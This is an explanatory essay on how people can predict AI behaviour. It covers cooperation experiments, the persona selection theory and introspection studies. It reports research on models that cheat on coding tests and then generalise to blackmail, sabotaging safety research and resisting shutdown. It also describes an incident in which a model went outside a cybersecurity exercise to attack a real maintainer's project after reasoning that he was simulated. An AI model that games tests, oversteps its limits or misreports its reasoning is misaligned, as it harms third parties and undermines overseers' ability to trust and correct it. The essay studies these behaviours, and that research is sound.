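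Expectations about cooperation can go out of date just as quickly. In *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026), students played repeated prisoner's dilemmas against GPT-5.2, knowing it was an AI. After every round there was an 80% chance of another. GPT-5.2 cooperated in the first round of at least 89% of games, whereas GPT-4o had cooperated only 10% of the time. The two results aren't directly comparable, because GPT-4o played single-round games, in which a player always earns more by defecting (refusing to cooperate). In a repeated game, the other player can retaliate.

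When they couldn't chat with GPT-5.2 beforehand, students opened with cooperation only 50–65% of the time, and about 40% of them played as if they had decided always to defect. GPT-5.2 mostly copied its opponent's previous move, so a student who always cooperated could expect about 150 points from a game of average length, and one who always defected about 105. Some students seem to have worked this out as they played, since both sides cooperated in 34% of rounds in the first three games and 52% in the last three. Unlike people using a chatbot in everyday life, they saw what the AI had chosen after every round. Chatting with GPT-5.2 before each game helped even more, raising students' own cooperation from 49% to 84%.

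However, someone who refuses to cooperate with an AI doesn't necessarily expect it to defect. Anwar and Georgalos cite a 2021 study by Karpus and colleagues, in which people expected an AI to be as cooperative as a human but cooperated with it less and felt less guilty about exploiting it. *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2025) reports less fairness, trust and cooperation when language models were involved in two-player games. Some of these results could also come from people predicting an AI's choices correctly but treating it worse than they would treat a person.

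Players also distinguish between kinds of machine. Participants interviewed for *When Trust Collides* (2025) said they judged a human opponent's character and predicted moves from their experience of similar people, whereas they regarded AI that follows fixed rules as predictable. *Opposite effects of human and optimising-machine labels on escalation* (Ferraz and Houf, 2026) tested how much such distinctions matter by varying what 1,395 people were told about an opponent separately from who the opponent was. Pairs of players bid for a 100-point prize. Both paid their final bid, but only the higher bidder won, so players often kept bidding to avoid losing what they had already bid.

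Telling people that their opponent was or might be human raised the typical final price by 6.7 points. Telling them that it might be an AI "trained to play optimally" lowered the price by 8.8 points. Neither calling it simply "an AI" nor saying that it was trained to imitate humans had a detectable effect. Ferraz and Houf measured bids, not predictions, so their results don't show whether the descriptions made anyone's expectations more accurate. But actually facing an AI lowered the price by the same 9.3 points whether it was trained to imitate people or to play optimally. Participants who bid less against an AI described as "optimal" were therefore responding to a difference in training that had almost no effect on the price.

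## When treating an AI as a character predicts its behaviour

Most people who tried to predict GPT-4o's choices started from their own. Someone who knows a colleague well can do better by reasoning from his character. If he hates letting people down, she expects him to stay late for a client, even if she would go home herself. Some researchers think the same method works on language models.

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, make the fullest case for predicting an AI's behaviour by treating it as a character. They work at Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, and credit the basic idea to several earlier writers. Pretraining, the first stage of a language model's training, teaches it to predict how a text continues. Suppose the text is a story in which Linda asks David for a job reference, not knowing that he wants the same job. To continue the story well,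 the model has to keep track of what each of them knows and wants. Because it has learned from a vast number of stories, speeches and forum arguments, it can simulate many different characters.

Later training, called post-training, uses dialogues between a user and an "Assistant" and rewards helpful, accurate replies. According to the persona selection model, this mostly selects and refines one of the characters the language model can already simulate. The Assistant's traits then guide what the chatbot does in situations its training never covered.

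Marks and colleagues think it makes sense to attribute beliefs and goals to the Assistant, the character that the network produces, much as readers attribute them to Hamlet. They are wary of attributing them to the network itself. In Dennett's terms, they take the intentional stance towards the character but not the network.

### Training a model to cheat

Suppose a company trains a model on coding tasks that a program marks automatically, and the model learns to cheat, for example by making its code exit before the tests run. Marks and colleagues ask what sort of character would cheat like this. Someone who cheats without being asked may well be dishonest in general, so they would expect the Assistant to behave worse outside coding too, whereas someone who thinks of the model as a tool with a bad habit would expect only more cheating on code. But if the instructions had asked for the cheating,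 it would only show that the Assistant does as it is told. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a short summary of the theory, compares the two cases to a child learning to bully and a child learning to play a bully in a school play.

Under a strict version of the theory, each training example is evidence about which character is speaking. Imagine that a model can simulate three programmers. When not told to cheat, the honest one cheats on one task in 1,000, and the other two cheat on half of their tasks. All three are equally likely to cheat if told to. Bayes' rule then gives the following probabilities.

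| Character | Before training | After one unrequested cheat | After one requested cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 94% | 3% | 94% |
| Cheats on tests but is otherwise decent | 5% | 81% | 5% |
| Dishonest about everything | 1% | 16% | 1% |

When the model cheats without being asked, the thoroughly dishonest character becomes 16 times as likely, while cheating on request doesn't change the probabilities. But however often the model cheats, a character who cheats but is otherwise decent remains five times as likely as the dishonest one, because both cheat equally often. Predicting how far the misconduct will spread therefore requires knowing which traits go together in the text the model learned from, as well as asking what sort of person would cheat. Marks and colleagues consider this strict version too strong an account of real training, but it shows how the reasoning works.

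Anthropic reports that when it trained Claude to cheat on coding tasks, Claude also sabotaged safety research and expressed a desire for world domination. When Anthropic instructed Claude to cheat on the tasks, this wider misconduct did not appear. Researchers call the spread from narrow bad training to broad misconduct "emergent misalignment".

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, independently repeated the experiment with Meta's Llama-3.3-70B. They gave it 103 coding problems with faulty tests and hints about how to cheat. The models that learned to cheat did so almost every time by the end of training. Jose and Stastny then put them in situations unrelated to coding. In one, a model could use blackmail to stop a company from installing a monitoring system. In another, it could frame a colleague for breaking financial rules.

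The five cheating models scored between 0.25 and 0.36 on a combined measure where higher is worse. Models that had practised on problems with no loopholes scored lower. Models whose training instructions said that cheating was acceptable also scored lower, even though these models cheated too. Both halves of the character prediction held in this experiment, but they may not hold everywhere. Jose and Stastny cite another replication, by Golechha and colleagues, in which telling models that cheating was acceptable had no measurable benefit.

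Asking for bad behaviour during training can reduce that behaviour later. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on code that passed the one visible test and failed the others. The model cheated less on ordinary requests afterwards if the training prompts had asked for code like this. Someone expecting a simple habit would have predicted the same amount of cheating either way, because the model had practised on the same code. But in a similar experiment on flattery, the method became much less effective when the researchers replaced "Behave" with "Respond" in an instruction to treat the user's solution as correct, a change few people would expect to affect a person's character.

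### Characters that appear on cue

A model that behaves well on standard tests may still have learned the bad character. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained GPT-4.1 to write insecure code for users who said they needed it for teaching. The model gave almost no harmful answers to ordinary questions. When the researchers added wording that resembled the training requests, 7.1% of its answers to the same questions were harmful. Models trained on secure code gave almost no harmful answers with or without the added wording. The rate for GPT-4o was only 0.3%.

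Another of their experiments is harder to explain by any single character. They trained GPT-4.1 on answers that matched Hitler's biography, with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". The trained models almost never gave their name as Hitler without that instruction, but nearly always did with it when a question used the format of the training examples. Many also did so when told "Never adopt any unexpected characters", which a person who understood the sentence would not have done. The models seem to have responded to familiar words regardless of what the instruction meant.

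Dubiński and colleagues suggest that models learn "conditional personas", which appear only in certain contexts. The idea of a character still applies, but it is less useful for prediction because someone who has seen only the well-behaved persona can't know which innocent words will bring out another.

### Signs of a character in replies and inside the network

Some results are very hard to explain without something like a character. Marks and colleagues mention a model that researchers trained to use archaic names for birds. Its output then included the claim that the United States has 38 states, which was true in the 1880s. Bird names and the number of states have little in common except that a nineteenth-century speaker would have used the old names and given the old number.

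Chatbots also describe themselves as human without being trained to. Claude writes about "our ancestors" when explaining why people crave sugar. Another Claude model, running a vending machine, promised to deliver a customer's order itself and said it was wearing a blazer. These self-descriptions are false, but they are what one would expect from a model drawing on human characters.

A model's emotional language may help people predict what it will do. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes produces panicked text while playing Pokémon, and its decisions seem to get worse when it does. A user who took such text as a warning of bad decisions would probably be right, whether or not the model feels anything.

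The character need not be human. When researchers began Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a phrase about hiding its secret goal, the model continued with "making paperclips". This is the standard goal of the AI in stories about AI takeover, and Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that Claude's training encouraged such a goal. Someone who knew those stories might have predicted the answer better than someone who imagined a human with a secret.

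Researchers have also looked for characters inside the networks. Marks and colleagues describe work by Wang and others on versions of GPT-4o that had become broadly misaligned after narrow training. One pattern of internal activity controlled the misconduct more strongly than any other. It was also active when the model processed quotations from morally dubious characters. The model behaved worse when the researchers strengthened this pattern and better when they suppressed it. This is stronger evidence than a resemblance between a chatbot's replies and a person's, because the researchers changed the pattern and saw the behaviour change. However, Marks and colleagues warn that patterns left over from pretraining may be easier to interpret than new ones, in which case researchers will find too much evidence for the theory.

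### Mistakes that no character would make

Language models have also answered that 9.11 is greater than 9.9 and miscounted the letter R in "strawberry". When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 reasoned that it does, answered no, then apologised and changed its answer to yes. People rarely contradict themselves like this about simple sums.

Marks and colleagues answer by comparing a language model to a novelist. Suppose a character in a novel says that water boils at 50°C. The novelist may have wanted the character to make a mistake, or may not know the right temperature. Likewise, a language model may simulate a knowledgeable Assistant but lack the knowledge to do it well. On this view, the theory predicts what the Assistant will try to do, and the model's abilities determine whether it succeeds.

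This limits what a user can predict by thinking about a chatbot's character. Doing so may help her guess whether the chatbot will refuse a request or flatter her, but it is little help in predicting which sums the chatbot will get wrong. This is consistent with the experiments on human projection.

The answer also makes the theory hard to disprove, because almost any strange reply could be a failed attempt to play the character. One of Anthropic's own experiments shows this difficulty. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was flipping a coin to choose between a dice problem and a plan to poison a city's water. In Claude's continuations, the coin landed on the dice problem 88% of the time and on the poisoning 1% of the time. Before post-training, the same model typically gave the two sides about equal chances.

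This message was the user's, so the Assistant was not supposed to be speaking. Marks and colleagues offer several explanations. The network may have acquired preferences of its own, which people picture as a "shoggoth", an alien creature wearing a friendly mask. It may have learned to tell stories in which things go the Assistant's way. Or the Assistant's traits may leak into other characters. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right. If the network does have its own preferences, it could override the Assistant, and knowing the Assistant well would not be enough to predict what the AI will do.

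Even a simple rule for switching characters could mislead a user. Marks and colleagues imagine training a model to deny any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. The model might learn to simulate someone who knows what happened and lies about it, or it might switch to a character whose knowledge ends in 2020 and who is therefore telling the truth. The denial would sound the same in both cases, but a user would have reason to expect lies on other subjects only if the model were simulating the liar.

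### Chuck, Wilson and a second observer

In the film *Cast Away*, Chuck is stranded on an island, where he befriends and talks to a volleyball he names Wilson. Sceptics think that people who see a mind in a chatbot are doing much the same. In *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, Keeling and Street (2026) argue that the two cases differ because attributing thoughts to Wilson doesn't help Chuck predict the ball's movements, which physics explains completely.

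They then imagine that Chuck's brother Schmuck arrives, and that each brother has to predict Wilson's behaviour from its personality without consulting the other. Nothing the ball does could correct either of them, so there is no reason for their predictions to agree. But if two users both expect a chatbot's character to refuse a request and it complies, both have the same reason to change their minds. Keeling and Street conclude that the character has a pattern of behaviour that isn't only in one user's imagination.

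Keeling and Street take their standard from Dennett's later work on "real patterns". On this view, something has beliefs and desires if attributing them to it predicts its behaviour more efficiently than a physical or functional description does. Keeling and Street don't try to prove this view, and someone who thinks a mind requires more can still accept their claim about prediction.

A character can be useful for prediction without having a mind of its own. In an example from Keeling and Street, Roberta plays a ruthless queen in a game of Dungeons & Dragons. Another player can predict the queen's next move from the queen's hatred of bards. But Roberta's own wishes and her ideas about the queen explain the same move, and they also explain what happens when Roberta stops playing, so there is no need to suppose that the queen has a separate mind. Keeling and Street argue that a language model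 has no equivalent of Roberta, because the network lacks a coherent psychology apart from the character. This step fails if the shoggoth view is right and the network does have such a psychology.

The philosopher Jonathan Birch objects that a chatbot conversation contains no lasting character. One reply may come from a data centre in Vancouver and the next from one in Virginia, with only the text of the conversation connecting them. Keeling and Street respond that the character exists in the conversation, so identical copies of a model can take turns to continue it. The location hardly matters to a user making predictions, but a switch to a different model halfway through would matter, because the new model might not continue the character in the same way.

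Agreement between independent observers is a useful test, but Keeling and Street offer a thought experiment and no data. The experiment on GPT-4o's choices suggests how untrained observers would do. Generous and stingy participants made different predictions about the same average, so part of their disagreement came from the participants themselves, as it would with Chuck and Schmuck. But they hadn't seen any of the chatbot's choices, and Keeling and Street expect observers to agree only after they have used its behaviour to correct their predictions.

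Observers can also agree and be wrong. The Ojibwe at Berens River agreed about the forest fire because they shared an assumption about fires, and users may share assumptions about chatbots. In a fair test, people would write down their predictions separately, and researchers would compare these with one another and with what the chatbot did. The test would also need a group that reasoned only from how the system works, since two people can agree on what a thermostat will do without giving it a personality.

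That last group might do just as well in some conversations. Keeling and Street concede that if a user tells a chatbot "You are a pirate", the instruction and the model's training to predict text are enough to explain why it then talks like a pirate.

### Explanations that need no character

Shanahan warned in 2022 that words like "believes" can mislead people about a system that generates likely continuations of text. A year later, he and two co-authors proposed describing chatbots as role-playing characters. The two positions are compatible if such words apply to the character and not to the network. But users still have to decide whether to base a prediction on the character or the network, and reasoning about how the network was trained sometimes works better than reasoning about the character.

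Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, discuss a case in which researchers found that some models sabotaged attempts to shut them down, even when told to allow it, and took this as a sign of self-preservation. Later work traced much of the behaviour to unclear instructions and to training that rewarded finishing tasks. If the model is a character that wants to survive, it should resist shutdown even when it has no task left, and clearer instructions should make little difference. If it has instead learned to finish its tasks, it should stop resisting once the instructions make clear that shutdown comes first. A defender of character reasoning could say that the Assistant was conscientious and not afraid of death, but she would probably have chosen that character only after learning about the training.

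A simpler mechanism may also explain why asking for bad behaviour limits its spread. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in a different paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, trained a model on answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training instructions said "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English but often still used capitals. They suggest that the instruction made the Spanish less surprising, so training changed the model's general behaviour less. Asking a model to cheat would make the cheating less surprising in the same way.

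Surprise explains why a request reduces the change, but not what the change will be when nobody makes a request. Thinking of the model as a dishonest character gives a reason to expect that training it to cheat on code would make it start blackmailing people rather than, for instance, switch to Spanish.

Even so, harmless training can produce some of the same misconduct. Gupta and colleagues trained a small Llama model on unpopular tastes in art and music, and 5.88% of its coherent answers to other questions counted as misaligned. Training on crude toilet humour gave 4.52%. Few people would have predicted this beforehand, though one could say afterwards that a person who flaunts bad taste also enjoys shocking people. The measurements are also uncertain, since the rate of misalignment ranged from 3.7% to 12.9% when Gupta and colleagues scored identical answers in different ways. They want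 researchers who use words like "deception" to say exactly what behaviour they mean and to test simpler explanations first.

The idea of a single "bad character" may also be too crude to predict how a model will misbehave. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) measured eight kinds of behaviour separately and found that models with similar overall rates of misbehaviour could differ greatly in what they did wrong. A user who knew only that a model had "turned bad" would not know whether to expect flattery or lies.

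How far a trait spreads depends partly on details of training that no description of the character would include. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) trained five models to give unsafe or flattering answers on one subject and tested them on others. The rate of bad answers on the first subject predicted the rate on the others, even for a model left out of the calculation. The median R², which is 1 for perfect prediction, was 0.67 for unsafe answers and 0.94 for flattery. But when they trained only the last few layers of the network, unsafe medical advice spread less to other subjects. The model could still give as much bad medical advice as before, so a user judging its character from that advice alone would have expected the same spread.

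Mukherjee and colleagues extrapolated with useful accuracy to models and subjects they had left out. These results are also evidence against the most pessimistic view, which Worden (2026) defends in *AI and World Models*. He argues that nobody can build a manageable theory of a large neural network, so passing one test never justifies confidence about the next. He compares such a network to a calculator that looks up answers in an enormous table of unknown origin. He is right that good results don't guarantee safety, but a user deciding how much to trust a chatbot can benefit from a good estimate even without a guarantee.

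### Whether anyone predicted these results in advance

A theory may explain known results and still predict new ones poorly. Betley and colleagues reported emergent misalignment in 2025, a year before Marks and colleagues named the persona selection model. Marks and colleagues describe such results as surprising. The comparison in which users asked for insecure code came closer to a real test, because Betley and colleagues included it to check whether the bad code alone caused the misconduct.

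Jose and Stastny later tested another prediction of the theory. Marks and colleagues hold that a model can learn about the Assistant from documents as well as from dialogues. In one experiment they cite, a model was trained on documents that described an AI called Pangolin as responding in German, and it responded in German when told to be Pangolin. Jose and Stastny therefore trained Llama on about 56,000 invented documents that described cheating as a helpful way to expose flaws in tests. The trained model expressed approval of cheating and defended that view when challenged. If cheating no longer implied bad character, learning to cheat should have done little further harm.

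These models scored between 0.37 and 0.55 for misconduct, all worse than the worst ordinary cheating model. Jose and Stastny suspect that the documents strengthened the link between cheating and misconduct that they were meant to break. In a further experiment, documents linking cheating to particular ethical views did give the cheating models those views. New associations may therefore be easier to add than old ones are to remove, but nobody would have known that from the model's statements about cheating alone.

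AI systems also struggle to predict a model's behaviour from its training data. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) asked them whether training a given model on a given dataset would make a particular kind of misconduct more common. Leading models had AUCs between 0.48 and 0.65, so some did no better than guessing. The researchers then built a forecaster that reached 0.801, relying mainly on a rating of how strongly the data pushed a model towards any kind of misconduct. That rating is close to asking what sort of character the data suggests, so asking about character seems useful for forecasting.

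Asking a good question doesn't guarantee well-calibrated probabilities. When Chen and colleagues gave the same ratings and background figures to GPT-5.6 Sol, it told riskier cases from safer ones nearly as well as the forecaster that had learned from past results, with an AUC of 0.785. But its probabilities were less accurate, with a Brier score of 0.206 compared with 0.134 (lower is better). Misconduct increased in about 22% of cases, so answering "22%" every time would have scored about 0.17, which is better than GPT-5.6 Sol's score.

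It is also unclear how long character will remain a good guide to an AI's behaviour. Marks and colleagues had the impression, not based on measurement, that the theory did not become less useful during 2025, when post-training grew substantially. They expect that much longer post-training could produce goals that belong to no character. *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety*, an essay about artificial superintelligence, accepts that persona selection has had successes but calls it an incomplete account of current and future AI.

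### What an ordinary user has to go on

Researchers who predict a model's behaviour from its character usually know what it was trained on, and they can ask it the same question hundreds of times. A user knows neither the training data nor how the model behaves with other people. Chen and colleagues tested AI forecasters, not humans, so their results don't show how well people would do even if they had the data.

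Users can draw on the conversation itself to predict what a chatbot will do next. A user whose chatbot has just apologised at length for sounding condescending can reasonably expect another apology if she complains again. Feedback like this seems to have helped the students who played repeated games against GPT-5.2, but frequent use alone didn't help people predict GPT-4o's choices.

What a user learns about one chatbot's character may not apply to another. In *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) told several small models to answer as particular kinds of people. A persona's effects could be predictable within one model but not carry over to the others. A user who knows what to expect from a "blunt" persona in one chatbot should test that persona in another chatbot before relying on it there.

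## Whether an AI's account of itself can be relied on

A user who doesn't know how a chatbot was trained can still ask it how it works and what it would do. People learn a lot about one another this way. If a colleague turned down a supplier last month, the easiest way to find out whether she would do it again is to ask her why.

A person's account of herself helps others predict what she will do only if she has some access to her own reasons, remembers what she has done, and stays much the same person. The values she professes must also influence her actions. Listeners seldom check these assumptions because they are roughly true of most adults, but each one needs testing with an AI.

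### How a model adds 36 and 59

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, adds 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. One path through the network estimates the sum at about 92. Another finds the last digit using a memorised rule that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together they give 95.

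The researchers then asked the model how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens, which is the method taught in schools. But when the researchers traced the network's activity in this conversation, they found the same two paths as before. They suggest that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text and learned to do sums by a separate process, so its explanation need not match its method.

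The difference could matter to someone deciding which sums to check. If the model carried digits, its mistakes should occur in sums that require carrying. With the two-path method, a mistake could come from a poor estimate instead. For example, 31 + 44 requires no carrying, but if the model estimated the sum at 69, it would answer 65, the nearest number ending in 5, instead of 75. This example is hypothetical, since the researchers didn't study the model's errors.

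Their method also has limits. They trace a simplified copy of the model, then test the results by altering the real one. This gave them a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

Some of Claude's explanations of how it reached an answer are accurate. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that when Claude worked out the square root of 0.64, its written steps matched a step inside the network. When asked for the cosine of a large number, it claimed to have done a calculation, but the researchers found no trace of one. When they gave it a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards to find steps that led to that answer. A user who saw only the written steps would have little chance of telling these cases apart.

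### People also make up their reasons

In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often don't know why they did something either. In one of their studies, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None gave position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it had affected them.

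Nisbett and Wilson thought that people explain their own behaviour with the same everyday theories they would apply to anyone else. Claude, like the shoppers, gave the explanation that people usually give. But these theories are about people, so they may not fit Claude. A woman who says she carried the 1 may also be guessing, but she probably learned to carry at school, so her guess is likely to be right.

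### Planting a thought and asking about it

To test whether a model can report on its own processing, researchers need to know the right answer in advance. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) knew it because he had put a concept into the network himself. He recorded a Claude model's internal activity when it read "Tell me about" followed by a word such as "dust", then subtracted its average activity for other words to get a pattern that stood for dust. He told the model that he might inject a thought into its network, added the pattern to its activity, and asked whether it noticed an injected thought.

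A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injected thought and named it correctly. The report had to come before any mention of the word, since the model could otherwise have inferred the answer from its own reply. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time at the best settings. In one failed trial, Lindsey injected "ocean" and the reply was "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

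None of the released models raised a false alarm in 100 trials without an injection. In this test, a listener learns much more from a yes than from a no. Suppose a researcher injects a thought in half of all trials, and a model reports a fifth of those thoughts and never raises a false alarm. If the model reports a thought, there must be one, but if it reports nothing, the chance that there is one falls only from 50% to 44%.

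Lindsey got weaker results when he asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual. It said yes in 42% of trials with an injected thought and 20% of trials without one, and only 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had noticed the thought. Lindsey also warns that the model may invent the extra details in its successful replies, such as how intense the thought felt.

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. The models often detected an injection without identifying the concept. About three-quarters of Qwen's wrong answers were "apple". At one setting, an injection also led Qwen to report 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands. It reported injected thoughts more often than that, so Lederman and Mahowald conclude that it was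 detecting something real. They compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's view that people may correctly sense something unusual and then make up an account of what it is.

There is some evidence that models have more information about their internal states than this. *Latent Introspection* (2026) stopped the injection before asking the model about it, so the injection couldn't directly push the model towards a word as it answered. Under some prompts, the answers still carried information about which concept had been injected.

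In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave three smaller models an easier task. The models had to say which of ten positions in a text the researchers had disturbed, or answer "none".

| Study | Model | Correct reports | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey | Claude Opus 4.1 | About 20% named the thought | 0 in 100 |
| Lederman and Mahowald | Qwen3-235B | Up to 54% noticed, up to 14% named it | 0 in 30 |
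| Lederman and Mahowald | Llama 3.1 405B | Up to 32% noticed, up to 13% named it | 0 in 50 |
| Zou and colleagues | Three smaller models | 44–66% found the position (chance is 10%) | 11–37% |

The last row makes the models look slightly better than they are, because Zou and colleagues kept the concepts that had worked best in earlier trials. The false alarm rate also depended heavily on how they labelled the positions. With nothing inside it disturbed, Llama 3.1 8B raised a false alarm 3% of the time when the labels were letters in alphabetical order, and 87% of the time when they were digits in a shuffled order.

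Zou and colleagues also found that one small group of components affects whether these models report a change, and another affects which position they name. Resetting the first group could make a model answer "none" even though the second group still held the position. A model can therefore contain information about itself but report that it noticed nothing.

*All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) describes a more extreme case. The researchers gave models an internal "pain" state that changed the models' behaviour and was detectable in the network. The models could learn to name this state without error if trained to, but none of the ways of asking produced more reports of it than the controls did, apart from one excess of 2.2 percentage points. A user who asked one of these models whether anything was wrong would have learned almost nothing.

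### Whether a model can predict itself

A model may be better than an outsider at predicting what it will do. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes an experiment in which Binder and others trained a model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations. Its predictions were more accurate than those of a second model trained on records of the first one's behaviour. This suggests that the first model was using information about itself that the records didn't contain. But the survey also cites a study in which Song and others asked models whether sentences were grammatical. A model's answers matched its own probabilities for those sentences no better than they matched other models' probabilities.

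Training can make models better at predicting their own behaviour. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), models learned to predict whether an edit to a prompt would change their answer. This training also made them much better at judging whether they would have answered differently without a hint, a kind of test they had not trained on.

Training a model to talk about itself can also produce false reports. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) describes an add-on that makes models report habits they have picked up in training. With the add-on, models without those habits often reported them anyway. To judge whether a chatbot's report of a bias is true, a user would need to know how often it reports biases it doesn't have.

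### What a model calls harmful and what it does

If a colleague says that reading other people's email is wrong, most people will think she is less likely to do it. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, has studied a case where this kind of inference failed badly.

In July 2026 UK AISI gave Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, a cybersecurity exercise with internet access. The model went outside the exercise and tried to attack a real software project whose maintainer was not involved. According to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), the attempt did no real-world harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of the 43 runs, and notes that UK AISI had switched off the safeguards used in Anthropic's general releases.

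Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the case in simulation, starting just before the attack. They gave the model a summary of its work so far and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. In some runs they let the model continue its task, and in others they asked it about the maintainer and what the exercise allowed.

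With about four pieces of information about the maintainer added, most of the model's answers, when it was asked, described the attack as harmful and out of bounds. But the model still attacked in every run, even with all 16 pieces added. When the researchers also added an explicit order not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

One possible reason is that the question raises something the model might not otherwise have considered. In the runs where they attacked, models reasoned explicitly about real-world harm between 11% and 57% of the time, depending on the model. Someone who asks "Would this hurt anyone?" makes the model consider harm, and so is no longer observing what it does when nobody asks.

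Järviniemi and colleagues also think that Mythos 5 engaged in a form of motivated reasoning. It often concluded from a file for AI coding assistants in the project that the maintainer was simulated, though human programmers use such files too. All the clearly invalid arguments the researchers found led to this conclusion, which allowed the model to carry on. They suspect its training put too much weight on finishing tasks, but they had no access to the training details.

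Six of the seven models in this part of the study often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The result depends partly on the question, because only three models showed a clear gap between answers and conduct when the researchers asked just whether the maintainer was real. The researchers also studied only cybersecurity exercises, so the results can't show whether a chatbot that disapproves of flattery will flatter its users.

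People also fail to live up to their stated values, but listeners know a good deal about when this happens. Friends of a man on a diet know that his resolve is weakest late at night, and they can allow for it. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Mythos 5's training in good conduct may carry over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions, and few users would guess this from talking to it.

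### A memory that someone else can edit

A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so on long tasks the software replaces the record of earlier work with a summary, and the model continues from that. Järviniemi and colleagues edited this summary to replay the attack with different information. Mythos 5 sometimes remarked that parts of the summary contradicted each other, but it no longer had the fuller record to check.

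Within a conversation, a model may be able to draw on more than the text when it explains what it said. In another experiment, Lindsey put the word "bread" into Claude's reply where it made no sense. When asked about it in the next turn, Claude said the word was an accident. But when Lindsey also injected the pattern for "bread" into the network's activity from before the reply, Claude accepted the word as its own. Claude seems to have checked for a trace of an earlier intention and mistaken the injected pattern for one. Such a check is roughly what people hope a speaker does when they ask "Did you mean that?"

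People can be fooled in a similar way, so the model doesn't look clearly worse than a person on this point. In a 2005 experiment by Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues, participants chose the more attractive of two photographed faces, and the experimenters sometimes secretly handed them the other photograph. The participants noticed no more than about a quarter of the swaps, and many gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made.

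The larger difference is memory between conversations. A colleague who promises to double-check dates from now on will usually remember next week. If a chatbot makes the same promise, a new conversation won't include it unless the software has saved it and shows it to the model again. To judge whether the chatbot will do what it promised, a user needs to know what the software saves, which she can't learn from the sincerity of the reply.

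### The same name on a different model

Even a perfect record of past conversations won't help much if a different model is now reading it. In 100 simulated scenarios based on the July case, Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, while its successor, Mythos 5.1, did so in 0.3%. Anyone who expected the two to behave alike would have been badly wrong. But the newer Claude models were also more likely to recognise that the scenarios were tests of their conduct, so it might also be wrong to conclude that Mythos 5.1 is safe.

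The reliability of a model's self-reports can also change with its training. Lindsey tested variants of Claude that had the same initial training as the released models but different later training. Some of them often claimed to notice thoughts that nobody had injected. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that Google's official Gemma chat model detected injections 38.2 percentage points more often than it raised false alarms. When the researchers trained the same base model themselves, the largest gap they achieved was 4.6 points. A user who has learned how far to trust one version's self-reports would therefore have to reassess them in the next version.

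New instructions can have a similar effect without any change to the network. Companies usually give a chatbot instructions that users don't see, and can rewrite them overnight. If the persona selection model is right that users are dealing with a character, new instructions may bring in a different one. Someone whose chatbot has questioned her weak arguments for months may conclude from its sudden approval that her arguments have improved, when the company has only told it to be more encouraging.

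Hallowell's Ojibwe friends were wary of appearances because a person could change his outward form and remain the same person inside. Chatbot users have the opposite problem, because a different model can write the replies while the name, tone and saved conversations stay the same.

### When to ask and when to watch

Asking an AI to explain itself is most useful when the user can check the answer. Suppose a manager has a chatbot rank job applicants and wants to know whether the universities they attended affected the ranking. If she asks, she may get an explanation like the one about carrying the 1. She would learn more by deleting the universities and running the ranking again. She should run each version several times, because the ranking may vary even when the input stays the same.

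She could also ask the chatbot which change to an application would alter its ranking, and then make that change to test the answer. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that larger models were better at suggesting edits that changed their decisions. But prompts that guided the models with a rationale made their suggestions look more like a human's and less likely to work.

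A user can also benefit from asking a chatbot, before it starts a task, what it understands the task to be. The answer may reveal a misunderstanding that she can correct. Her correction then becomes part of the text the model works from, so the exchange can improve the result even if the model has no insight into itself.

Watching an AI work is a better way to learn how it behaves on long tasks than asking it, but ruling out rare failures takes many observations. An AI that oversteps its instructions in 10% of tasks has only about a 4% chance of completing 30 tasks without overstepping. If it oversteps in 1% of tasks, that chance is 74%. After seeing 30 tasks with no overstepping, a user can be fairly sure that the AI doesn't overstep often, but not that it never will.

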